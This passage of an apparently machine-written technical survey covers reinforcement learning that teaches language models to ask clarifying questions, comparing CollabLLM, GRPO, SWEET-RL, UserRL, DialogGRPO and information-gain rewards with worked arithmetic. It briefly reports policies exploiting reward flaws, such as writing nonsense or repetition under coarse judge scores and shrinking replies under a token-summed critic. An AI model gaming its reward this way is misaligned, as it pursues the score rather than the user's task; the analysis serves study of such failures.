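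CollabLLM's documents received an average rating of 8.50 on a ten-point scale. In a summary published by Microsoft, Wu and colleagues report that it led the better of the two alternatives by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, which are small differences. The paper's larger figure, a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, appears to be the difference between the 56.9% of CollabLLM's users who rated their document very good (9–10) and the 39.3% of the ordinary model's users who did. The percentages suggest groups of about 60 people, so a gap of this size would be of borderline statistical significance.

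Participants spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the ordinary model, saving about two minutes out of roughly twenty, and 15.6% less than with the prompted model. Since everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, a good part of the saving probably came from shorter exchanges. The minimum also meant the study couldn't show whether good early questions would let people finish in fewer turns.

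Ratings during the conversation followed a similar pattern. The ordinary model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while the other two assistants' ratings rose, with CollabLLM's higher on average. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". A test with a fixed hidden goal can't measure this benefit, because the participant had no such goal until the assistant asked.

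Some participants also found CollabLLM's writing bland, or had to put in extra effort to make the result personal. Others complained about repeated questions, and one said that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". The reward did little to prevent repetition in document writing. If a repeated question and its answer use 45 tokens, the penalty is 0.0045, while one step on the judge's three-point scale is worth 0.5. The model would learn to avoid repetition only if the judge lowered its rating because of it.

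The study compared three complete assistants, so it can't show which part of CollabLLM's training helped. No participant used a model that had learned from the same documents with an immediate reward. Some of the benefit could therefore come from practice at writing documents, from GPT-4o's example replies or from the judge's rating. Zheng and colleagues also found that people tend to be more satisfied after answering clarifying questions, so the participants' ratings may partly reflect being asked questions.

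### The cost of looking ahead

With two further turns and three rollouts, scoring one reply can require six messages from the simulated user, six more replies from the model and three ratings from the judge. An immediate reward needs only one rating. The first stage of CollabLLM's training covered 7,457 turns. Scoring even two possible replies at each turn would require up to about 90,000 simulated user messages and as many replies from GPT-4o.

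The compute required grows in proportion to the number of possible replies, the number of rollouts and the length of the window. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a longer window, which can capture later benefits, and more rollouts, which make the estimate less noisy. Conversation trees can save some compute by letting several continuations share their early turns.

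Developers can make these choices in a released version of the method for verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models. As verl's *Recipe* (2025) explains, the model first writes several replies to each prompt, and a simulated user then continues the conversation from each one. The main settings are:

- `rollout.n`, the number of replies in each GRPO group.
- `num_repeat_rollouts`, the number of continuations for each reply.
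- `max_user_turns`, the largest number of further turns by the simulated user, which corresponds to *w*.
- `max_assistant_turns`, a separate limit on the assistant's turns.

Scoring eight replies to one prompt, with three two-turn continuations per reply, would take up to 48 simulated user messages, 48 further replies and 24 ratings. The released version trains with GRPO, but the original experiments used DPO and PPO.

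The recipe's maths example gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each, and tokens a weight of −0.0001. The penalty per token is one fifth of that in the original maths experiments. The developer can change or remove any of these weights. Removing the interactivity weight would provide the comparison missing from the original study and show how many of its questions the model would still ask if the reward depended only on the result and the user's effort.

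Volcano Engine, a cloud company that ran the recipe, reports in *How CollabLLM Redefines LLM Collaboration with Multi‑Turn Training* that models sometimes learned to write nonsense or repeat themselves when the judge's scores were too coarse. To fix this, the company scored task completion, interactivity and length separately, rejected badly formatted replies, and gave the judge more detailed criteria. The new interactivity rating averages scores for understanding the user, clarification and helpful suggestions, so clarification still earns a reward of its own, whether or not it changes the result.

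## Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

To score a reply, CollabLLM simulates the turns that follow it. A developer can instead let the policy hold a complete conversation with the simulated user, score the result once, and apply that score to everything the policy wrote. If the traveller gets the right ticket, the policy is rewarded for asking "Oregon or Maine?" no matter how many turns earlier it asked, so the developer doesn't have to choose a look-ahead window.

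This also takes much less simulation. Five conversations of four turns each require about 20 messages from the simulated user and provide 20 replies to train on. Scoring 20 replies with CollabLLM's main settings would take up to 120 messages. However, CollabLLM compares replies written at the same point in a conversation, whereas complete conversations may share only the opening request, so a difference between their scores could come from any turn.

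### One GRPO update

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a typical way to apply GRPO to dialogue. The policy holds four complete conversations about the same task, and each gets one score. The program subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the spread of the scores, and applies the resulting advantage to every word the policy wrote in the corresponding conversation.

Suppose that a user asks only for a flight to Portland, and the hidden goal is Portland, Maine, on Friday. The right ticket is worth 1 and each question subtracts 0.05. The policy holds five conversations:

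| What the policy does | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the city, asks about the day, books correctly | 0.90 | +0.56 |
| Asks about the city, the seat and the day, books correctly | 0.85 | +0.51 |
| Asks about the city, guesses the wrong day | −0.05 | −0.39 |
| Books Oregon immediately | 0 | −0.34 |
| Books Oregon immediately | 0 | −0.34 |

The average is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the final advantages range from +1.28 to −0.89. The update makes the policy's replies in the first two conversations more likely and its replies in the other three less likely.

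Phan and colleagues compute the training loss only on the words that the policy wrote. They keep the user's messages and the output of any tools in the context so that the policy can respond to them. If the loss included this text, the update would also raise the probability of user messages such as "Maine, please", and the policy would learn to write the user's lines.

### Why a good question can go unrewarded

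The question about the city is the same in the first three conversations, but the update makes it more likely twice and less likely once. In the third conversation, it gets a lower advantage than booking Oregon without asking, although the mistake came after the question. The question about the seat gets an advantage of +0.51 even though it contributed nothing.

These errors shrink over many groups, because a conversation with the seat question scores 0.05 less than an otherwise identical one without it. But scores have a spread of 0.44, so it would take roughly 600 conversations with the question and 600 without it for the 0.05 difference to reach twice its standard error.

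The policy can also learn nothing from a group. Suppose all five conversations end with the wrong ticket and only the ticket counts. Every score is 0, so every advantage is 0, even for a conversation in which the policy asked about the city, learned that it was Maine, and then booked the wrong day. Subtracting 0.05 for the question makes this worse. The scores are now −0.05 and four zeros, with an average of −0.01 and a spread of 0.02. After the division, the conversation with the good question has an advantage of −2 and each blind guess has +0.5, so even this small penalty strongly discourages the policy from asking.

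Groups with identical scores are common early in training. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled five conversations per task with two small models. All five scores were the same in 31–42% of groups on two benchmarks of conversations with simulated users, and in 76–81% on τ²-bench, which has longer tasks with tools. These figures include groups in which every conversation succeeded, but the untrained models failed most τ²-bench tasks, so most of the identical groups there were probably failures. Sampling more conversations per task helps somewhat. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, every conversation will fail in 59% of groups of five and 43% of groups of eight.

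The other problem is that GRPO can reinforce only what the policy tries. If a policy asks a question in 2% of its conversations, about 90% of groups of five conversations will contain no question. When one of those groups includes a lucky guess, the update makes guessing more likely and asking less likely. If the policy never asks, GRPO can't teach it to, however many groups it samples. Rewarding a question for the information it brings can give some credit to a failed conversation, but as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, that also requires some useful behaviour to reward.

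### Comparing conversations in 2024

Two methods from 2024 dealt with parts of this problem before GRPO became common for dialogue. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences between complete conversations, since raters can't judge a question without seeing what follows it. A preference model estimates which of two conversations is better, and a second network predicts from each turn how the conversation will compare, which helps divide the credit among turns.

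The main task was a lesson in which the teacher doesn't know at first how the student likes to learn. The policy played the teacher, and Gemini Ultra judged the finished lessons. Gemini Ultra preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations to one trained on ratings of single replies 95% of the time when the policy had 3 billion parameters, and 72% of the time when it had 770 million.

Shani and colleagues also tried a method similar to CollabLLM's look-ahead. They simulated the rest of the lesson after each of two possible replies at the same turn, then labeled which lesson ended better. According to a smaller judge model, the teacher trained on these labels lost to the one trained on whole conversations 63% of the time, and did no better than the one trained on ratings of single replies. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy changed, which is a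 reason to keep simulating during training, as CollabLLM's online versions do. However, the models were very small, and language models did all the judging.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) kept the comparison at a single turn but had the policy generate all its replies anew. In its method, REFUEL, the policy holds a conversation with a simulated user. The program then goes back to a random turn, where the policy writes a second reply and continues to the end again. The two conversations are identical up to that turn, so the difference between their final scores is an unbiased but noisy estimate of how much better one reply is than the other.

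Let *a* and *b* be the two replies and *r* the final score of each conversation. Training adjusts the policy so that

(1/η) × [ln(*p*_new(*a*) / *p*_old(*a*)) − ln(*p*_new(*b*) / *p*_old(*b*))] ≈ *r*_a − *r*_b

where *p* is the probability of a reply before or after the update, and η sets how far one update can move the policy. Unlike DPO, REFUEL uses the size of the difference, so a question that rescues the whole booking has more effect than one that saves a little time.

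Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 preferred its replies to the original model's 55.2% of the time at the first turn and 58.6% at the fifth. The win rate of a similar method, which started from conversations in an existing dataset instead of the model's own, fell from 58.3% to 54.6%. Training a model on its own earlier turns seems to help it later in a conversation. But with 500 test conversations, differences of three or four points could be due to chance. The win rates also don't measure whether the model asked better questions.

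### SWEET-RL: a critic with the reference solution

A critic is a network that estimates how well each turn is going. This is easier when the critic is given the hidden goal. For example, if the critic is told that the traveller wants to go to Maine on Friday and doesn't care about seats, it can identify which of the three questions was unnecessary. The policy can't be given this information, but the critic can because the developer discards the critic after training.

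*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea and introduces a benchmark, ColBench, to test it. In ColBench's programming tasks, the policy gets a short description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to find out the details. The simulated user has the reference code and answers questions in plain language, without writing code. The policy scores 1 if its function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In a second set of tasks, the policy has to create a web page. It submits drafts and the user describes how they differ from the intended page, so the policy learns more from submitting drafts than from asking questions.

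An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o both solved more of the programming tasks after a conversation than when they had to write the function immediately. Llama's success rate rose from 6.9% to 22.4%, and GPT-4o's rose from 16.2% to 40.4%.

Training has two stages. Zhou and colleagues first collected 15,000 programming conversations and paired better and worse attempts at the same task. The critic is another language model, with the reference code in its input. Its score for a turn, *A*, is the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the critic and under a frozen copy of the critic's starting model, averaged over the tokens in the reply. Training minimises

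−log σ(β(sum of *A* over the better conversation − sum of *A* over the worse one))

This is the DPO formula with a sum over turns. The data only show which conversation ended better, so the critic must learn from thousands of pairs which turns affected the outcome.

In the second stage, which needs no simulated user, the policy generates 16 possible replies at each turn of the collected conversations. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer replies from the top half to those from the bottom half.

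| Training method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Programming tasks solved | Web pages closer to the target than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

Removing the hidden information, the reference code, from the critic's input lowered the success rate to 31.2%, which was worse than using no critic at all. When the critic calculated its score as a sum over the reply's tokens instead of an average, the policy learned to write shorter and shorter replies and solved only 3.6% of the tasks. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO applied to whole conversations, and it did better only with more data.

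In simpler tasks, giving the critic the answer could bias it against questions. If the critic is told that a traveller wants Oregon, it will probably score booking Oregon immediately at least as highly as asking. If 70% of travellers want Oregon, the guess could then be the preferred response in most DPO pairs, even though asking is better on average. This is mostly not a problem in ColBench because a guess there is so rarely right.

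### UserRL: eight environments and four reward schemes

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GRPO on a wider range of conversations. They built eight environments, together called UserGym. In TravelGym the policy has to discover a traveller's preferences, in TelepathyGym it has to guess what the user is thinking of, and in IntentionGym it is given vague instructions from the IN3 dataset. Each environment lets the policy do one or more of three things: talk to the user, search, or submit an answer. A language model writes the user's replies, but fixed rules award points for progress.

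Since points can arrive at several turns, there are two choices to make. One is how to turn the points into a score for the conversation. Qian and colleagues compared a plain sum with a discounted sum, in which each further turn multiplies the value of a point by a constant γ below 1. The other choice is how to credit the turns within a conversation. Giving each turn only its own points made training collapse, because most turns earn none. They compared three alternatives:

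- Equal credit treats every turn alike, as ordinary GRPO does.
- Discounted credit gives a turn its own points plus the discounted points of later turns.
- Rescaled credit maps a turn's own points onto a range from 0.5 to 1, so that a turn with no points still gets something.

They trained two Qwen3 models on five of the environments, with eight conversations per task, and kept IntentionGym, TelepathyGym and a search environment for testing. In the table, IntentionGym scores can exceed 1 because they are totals of the points from several turns.

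| Credit for turns / conversation score | 8B model, all eight | 4B model, all eight | 4B model, TravelGym | 4B model, IntentionGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal / discounted | 0.565 | 0.527 | 0.509 | 1.81 |
| Rescaled / discounted | 0.534 | 0.515 | 0.508 | 1.74 |
| Discounted / discounted | 0.554 | 0.490 | 0.463 | 1.60 |
| Equal / plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 | 0.446 | 1.72 |
| Untrained | – | 0.293 | 0.141 | 1.74 |

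The discounted conversation score beat the plain sum with both models, and dividing the credit more finely between turns didn't help. Qian and colleagues point out that none of their formulas measures whether a question is useful. Rescaling gives an insightful question that earns no points the same credit as an irrelevant one, and discounting gives more credit to turns shortly before the points were earned.

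Discounting discourages questions, because each one delays the reward. If 70% of travellers want Oregon, booking immediately has an expected reward of 0.7, and asking first has an expected reward of γ. Asking is therefore better only if γ is above 0.7. A developer who chooses a low γ to encourage efficiency may get a policy that guesses instead of asking.

The overall averages also make it hard to see how little clarification improved outside the training environments. TravelGym supplies almost half of the test tasks, and the 4B model's score there more than tripled. On IntentionGym, by contrast, the best scheme raised the score only from 1.74 to 1.81, and another lowered it to 1.60. IntentionGym has only 40 test tasks, so these differences may be noise, and they are not good evidence that the policy learned a general habit of clarifying vague requests.

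Before reinforcement learning, each model was trained to imitate example conversations written by GPT-4o, up to 1,000 for each training environment. Models trained without this supervised step stopped improving early, and on some tasks the step more than doubled the final score. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a policy has to ask some questions before GRPO can reinforce the good ones. Kong and colleagues later trained models with the same equal-credit, discounted-score recipe but no supervised step. As training went on, the conversations had fewer turns and shorter replies, and the policy often acted before it had enough information.

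The choice of simulated user made a smaller difference. Training with GPT-4o as the user generally gave better results than training with Qwen3-32B, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, so the policy may have adapted to it. Qian and colleagues also had people play the user in two of the environments. In TelepathyGym, the 8B model's score rose from 0.56 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with people. GPT-4o tended to answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the task as a cooperative game and gave hints. On τ-bench, by contrast, simulated customers made the agent's work easier than real people did. A simulated user's strictness evidently depends a lot on its instructions.

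### Changing the training while it runs

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, report the highest scores so far for small models on these benchmarks. They use PPO, whose critic can assign credit to each turn separately. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 reads the conversations and training statistics, and changes the setup when it finds a problem. It can stop the simulated user from revealing too much, add a reward for partial progress, or adjust the optimiser. Part of the time, explicit rules simulate the user instead of a language model, which makes the replies easier to control.

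| Training method (Qwen3-4B) | ColBench programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 15.3% |
| PPO | 20.0% |
| PPO, with an agent told only to improve the training | 20.7% |
| UserRL | 34.2% |
| InfoPO | 43.9% |
| EAU | 60.0% |

PPO's critic achieved very little here by itself. Zhou and colleagues also found that a critic trained to predict the final result did worse than their own critic, even with the reference code. Most of EAU's gain must therefore come from the changes to the simulated user, the rewards and the training settings, although the experiment can't separate their effects. EAU also had a compute advantage, because the agent could use up to five training runs for each experiment and the comparison doesn't match the methods' total compute. These scores aren't comparable with SWEET-RL's 40.4%, which came from a different model and simulated user.

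### Conversation trees

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing replies at the same point in a conversation, but does all the simulation before training starts. The researchers took 4,930 complete requests sent to a commercial assistant and listed the intentions and details in each. They then wrote one version of each request that leaves out only what the user wants done, and a vaguer one that also leaves out most of the details. For example, a request for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner at about $120 a head becomes "Palo Alto Japanese food".

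For each training request, a program builds a tree of possible conversations. Each point in the tree represents the set of details the assistant has learned so far. A strong language model, which is shown what is still missing, suggests several questions, and the simulated user answers each one. A question that uncovers something new leads to a new point. The program doesn't continue from a question that uncovers nothing, but keeps it in the comparison as a bad example. Different orders of questions often uncover the same details, so the program merges points that represent the same set. A branch ends when the assistant knows enough to answer well or when the branch reaches a length limit.

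The reward for a question has two parts:

reward = α × min(new details, cap) + look-ahead value

The first part is the immediate gain, which is capped so that a question that uncovers many details at once doesn't dominate the comparison. For the look-ahead value, the program follows several random paths from the new point to the end of the tree and averages their results. A path's result is the quality of its final answer minus a penalty, λ, for each further question. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average look-ahead value of the questions at that point, minus λ. This approximates the remaining value of the conversation, since the assistant has to ask another question from the same position.

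Suppose a traveller hasn't mentioned the city, the day or the return date. Let α = 0.1, the cap = 2 and λ = 0.05. Assume each later question uncovers one detail and the final answer is perfect.

| Question | New details | Immediate gain | Look-ahead value | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City? | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.52 |
| City and day? | 2 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 | +0.73 |
| City, day and return date? | 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | +1.15 |
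| Window or aisle? | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.36 |

The advantages come from the same formula as in GRPO. Every question now has its own score, so a good question can still get credit despite a later mistake, and the policy doesn't have to discover good questions by chance. The policy then learns to imitate all four questions, each with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. Zhang and colleagues call the method DialogGRPO, but the policy never writes its own conversations during training, so the method is closer to weighted imitation than to the GRPO updates described earlier.

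The example also shows a preference for combining several questions into one. This works because the simulated user answers every part that matches a hidden detail, but a real person might answer only the first part.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 250 requests, each with one complete version and two vague ones. Coverage, scored from 0 to 1, measures how well the final answer matches the intentions and details in the original request.

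| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the intention was hidden | Asked when most details were hidden too | Asked when the request was complete | Coverage, vaguest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| Imitating the best paths in the trees | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

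The prompted model asked almost as often about complete requests as about vague ones, while the trained models were highly selective. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the comparison within groups, which they say discourages asking when every possible question is useless. But if all the questions in a group are equally useless, they all have an advantage of 0, so the comparison can't discourage them. The example conversations are a more likely explanation, because imitating them alone produced nearly the same restraint.

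Imitation also accounts for most of the increase in coverage. Look-ahead mattered more to the reward than immediate gain. Removing look-ahead lowered coverage on the vaguest requests from 0.67 to 0.60, which is worse than plain imitation. Removing immediate gain lowered it only to 0.66, although coverage on requests that hid only the intention fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

The skill transferred partly to other tasks. On ambiguous trivia questions from AmbigQA, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification 16% of the time, up from 1%, and a Gemma model trained the same way asked 34% of the time. Both models still answered most of the questions directly.

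Zhang and colleagues also compared DialogGRPO with the published CollabLLM model, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama as a base. CollabLLM asked questions about only 3–4% of the vague requests, while DialogGRPO did so for about 77–82%. The test is rather unfair to CollabLLM, which had trained on documents, code and maths instead of everyday requests. The extra questions raised coverage from 0.37 to 0.49 on the vaguest requests, but only from 0.59 to 0.61 when just the intention was hidden, so many of those questions did little to improve the answer. They did not compare DialogGRPO with GRPO on whole conversations, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from scoring each question separately and how much from using a stronger model to suggest the questions.

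## Rewarding a question for the information it brings

DialogGRPO gives each question its own score, but only after a program has mapped out the possible conversations. Scoring a question by how much the user's reply changes a model's probabilities needs less computation. If the reply makes Portland, Maine, more probable, the question gets a reward immediately, even if the policy later books the wrong day.

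This is an information-gain reward, and the basic formula is

gain = ln *P*(truth | conversation with the reply) − ln *P*(truth | conversation without it)

The gain is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If a reply raises the probability of the true goal from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10 nats. A useless question leaves the probability at 0.2, so the gain is 0. If a misleading reply lowers the probability to 0.1, the gain is −0.69 nats.

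Gains from successive replies add up. If a second reply raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, it earns another 0.41 nats, and the total is 1.50, the same as for a single reply that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9. A policy therefore can't collect more reward by splitting one question into several. The gain also depends on how surprising the truth was. If 70% of travellers want Oregon, the reply "Oregon" earns 0.36 nats and "Maine" earns 1.20, so the question earns more when guessing the likelier answer would have been wrong. The average gain is 0.61 nats.

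A 2025 method called IGPO (information gain-based policy optimization) used this idea to train search agents. Li, Wu and Meng describe it as rewarding each turn for how much it increases the policy's own probability of the correct answer. Later methods apply the idea to conversations with users and differ mainly in whether they track the probability of the user's goal, the correct answer, or the agent's next action.

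### The probability of the user's goal

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the clarifier, to work beside an agent in τ-bench. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's output, then asks the user one question or none.

The hidden goal is a short text, such as a request to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Let *g* be this text, *L* its length in tokens, *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the reply. The reward is

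*R* = (1/*L*) × [ln *P*(*g* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − ln *P*(*g* | *x*)]

The probabilities come from the clarifier itself. The program gives it the conversation followed by the goal, and records the probability it assigns to each token of the goal. Dividing by *L* keeps the reward from being larger just because the goal is long. If the clarifier asks no question, the reward is 0.

In the sneaker example, the agent already knew everything except the method of payment. One possible question asked the user to confirm the exchange. The average log-probability of the goal's tokens fell slightly, from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Another question asked how the user wanted to pay, and the reply named the gift card. The average rose to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, which means that a typical token of the goal became almost twice as probable. (This is a gain per token, so it isn't comparable with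 the 1.10 nats above, which is for a whole goal.)

Because the reward is based on tokens, a long gift card number counts for more than the single word "Maine", although the wrong city would harm the traveller more than the wrong card. The formula also leaves both the question and the reply out of the "before" version, so a question that happens to restate the goal correctly could earn some reward for its own wording.

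Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 retail conversations, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each point in a conversation, the clarifier wrote several candidate questions. A simulated user answered each one, with instructions not to reward vague questions. The test used 115 other retail tasks and 50 tasks from the airline domain, which was new to the clarifier. The agent was Qwen3-8B.

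| Clarifier | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Average | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 | 24.2 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings of the questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| Trained on the final probability only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 | 29.2 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 | 25.1 |

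The clearest effect was a drop in the number of questions, from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The improvement in success is much less certain, at about two more retail tasks and one or two more airline tasks than with no clarifier. Asking questions also had limited potential to raise success. Even when the user stated the whole goal at the start, the agent solved only 18.0% of tasks on average, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information.

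The result for training on the final probability alone is hard to explain. All the candidate questions in a group follow the same conversation, so they share the same earlier probability, and subtracting it can't change how they rank. The two versions may have scored silence differently, or the gap may be due to chance.

Tests with other agents are more encouraging. The trained clarifier raised the average success rate of each of the five agents that Deng and colleagues tried. They report a mean gain of 3.7 percentage points, although the figures for the individual agents average about 3.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, going from 33.3% to 39.7%. An untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters did about as well with that agent (39.6%), but it asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

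### The probability of the correct answer under a frozen model

CIGAsk, the method that Li, Wu and Meng propose, tracks the correct answer instead of the goal. In the PACIFIC dataset, for example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward without naming a year, and the correct answer is 73,260. The reward for a question is

gain = ln *P*_frozen(answer | conversation) − ln *P*_frozen(answer | conversation with the reply deleted)

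Both versions of the conversation contain the question, so only the reply can affect the gain. A frozen copy of the model computes the probabilities. The program limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats, multiplies it by 0.3, and adds the result to an outcome reward, the overlap (F1) between the policy's final answer and the correct one.

This reward is better suited to teaching a policy what to ask than when to ask. A conversation without questions produces no gain. When several conversations in a GRPO group contain questions, the program subtracts the average gain of those questions, so a question gets credit only for being more informative than average. If the group contains just one question, its gain is ignored because there is nothing to compare it with.

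CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus at the end of the conversation, based on the dataset's labels:

| Request | Policy asked | Policy didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li, Wu and Meng call the bonus asymmetric because answering a clear request directly earns 0 instead of +0.3. Since GRPO compares attempts at the same request, only the difference within a row matters. That difference is 0.6 for ambiguous requests and 0.3 for clear ones, so the bonus encourages asking about ambiguous requests more strongly than it discourages asking about clear ones. (If the attempts in a group differ in nothing else, dividing by the spread of the scores removes this asymmetry.)

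The tests of each part used 1,952 PACIFIC questions and a policy with 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the policy never asked anything and its F1 was 58.1.

| Reward | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | F1, all answers | F1, answers after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Outcome and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 | 73.3 |
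| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 | 76.8 |

The policy asks questions mostly because of the bonus, while information gain makes the questions more useful. Adding information gain to the other two rewards raised F1 after a question by almost 7 points. It mattered even more for a policy with 3 billion parameters, which learned to ask about as often without it but then got almost none of its later answers right. The bonus also improved the questions somewhat, since without it the policy was about twice as likely to produce a failed question, for example by writing the user's reply itself or restating the request.

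Adding information gain to the bonus hardly improved the policy's ability to tell ambiguous requests from clear ones. The policy asked questions 11 points more often on ambiguous requests and 9 points more often on clear ones. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so with all three rewards, roughly 60% of the conversations in which the policy asked a question would be about clear requests. Using all three rewards still looks worthwhile if questions take up little of the user's time. If asking lowered a conversation's F1 by 0.05, the average would fall only from 0.795 to about 0.777, still ahead of the other versions.

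The high rate on clear requests may be particular to that model. With the same rewards, Gemma-2-9B asked clarifying questions for 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, and Zephyr-7B did so for 71.2% and 4.4%. The Qwen policy also asked less often on trivia outside its training data, for 5.6% of the questions in one collection and 9.4% in another.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the results for different bonus sizes suggest that runs vary a good deal. Overall F1 was 70.2 with a bonus of 0.1 and 70.3 with a bonus of 0.5. Both are lower than the 73.6 that the policy reached with no bonus, which would be strange if the bonus were the only cause. Variation between runs could explain differences of a few points of F1, but the jump in asking from 17% to 76% is far too large to explain this way.

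The method's main practical limitation is that it needs the labels. Li, Wu and Meng suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers disagree, but they haven't tried this yet.

### Why freeze the model that keeps score

When the policy scores its own questions, as in IGPO, the scoring changes as the policy trains. The gain is the difference between the policy's probability of answering correctly with the replies and without them. It can grow because the replies help more or because the policy has become worse at answering without them. Scoring with a frozen model rules out the second cause.

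Li, Wu and Meng tested this by replacing the frozen model with the current policy and leaving everything else the same.

| Model that computes the gain | F1, all answers | F1, answers after a question | Asked about ambiguous requests | Difference from clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 61.3 points |
| Current policy | 60.7 | 35.9 | 23.3% | 13.5 points |

The version with the current policy also did much worse than the version with no information gain, which had an F1 of 74.4, so an unstable information reward can evidently be worse than none.

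Freezing the scorer doesn't always seem necessary. Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier that scored its own questions throughout, and its average reward rose steadily. They also plotted the probability of the goal before the question and after the reply. The first fluctuated without a clear trend while the second tended to rise, so the gap did not grow simply because the model had become worse at guessing. A developer who uses the current policy as the scorer should make the same plot.

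### The agent's own next action

Goals and correct answers aren't always on record. InfoPO, the method that Kong and colleagues developed, computes its information reward without either, by measuring how much the user's reply affects what the agent does next:

*r* = (1/*L*) × [ln *P*(next action | history, reply) − ln *P*(next action | history, placeholder)]

The next action is the one the policy took, *L* is its length in tokens, and the placeholder is the sentence "No information found." Suppose the user answers "Maine" and the policy books a ticket to Maine. If that booking, treated as one token, has probability 0.9 given the reply and 0.3 given the placeholder, the question's reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. If the policy instead asks about seats, the user says "I don't mind", and the policy books Oregon as it would have done anyway, the reward is about 0. The same formula applies to searches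 and other tool calls, since their results can also change the next action.

The reward measures influence, not correctness. If the user says "the one near Boston" and the policy books a flight to Boston, the question earns a high reward even though the ticket is wrong. To check whether worthless turns also earn reward, Kong and colleagues sorted actions on τ²-bench after training. Valid actions that didn't repeat earlier ones earned 0.380 on average, while repeated, invalid or empty ones earned 0.017. The gap is reassuring, although a valid action can still be the wrong one.

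This reward requires only two more passes of the model over existing text, whereas CollabLLM's look-ahead requires generating extra conversation. Training with the reward took about 1.6 times as long as training without it.

### What the theorems say

Kong and colleagues prove two results about this reward. One is that its average equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action, given the history. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof defines the probability without the reply as an average over all the replies the user might have given. In training, the program instead uses the placeholder and divides by the length of the action, so the theorem applies to an idealised version of the reward. They found that other placeholders, including random tokens, changed the average gain by less than 7%. The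 wording evidently matters little, but this doesn't show that any placeholder matches the average in the proof.

The other theorem sets a minimum. Suppose the user has one of *M* equally likely intentions, and the agent has to identify it with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The expected gains over the whole conversation must then add up to at least

ln *M* − *h*(δ) − δ ln(*M* − 1), where *h*(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ)

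The agent knows nothing about the intention at the start and can learn about it only from the replies. To succeed 90% of the time with eight possible intentions, it needs at least 2.08 − 0.33 − 0.19 = 1.56 nats of information from them. A yes-or-no reply can supply at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so the agent must ask at least three such questions.

Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success. An agent that asks which of eight seats the traveller prefers and books that seat gains 2.08 nats of information, but it may still have chosen a flight to the wrong city.

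### Combining information with results

InfoPO adds the information reward to the ordinary outcome reward, and gives it more weight when the outcomes say less. The program first turns each reward into an advantage, as in ordinary GRPO. The information advantage then gets the weight

β / (1 + e^(*s*/*T*))

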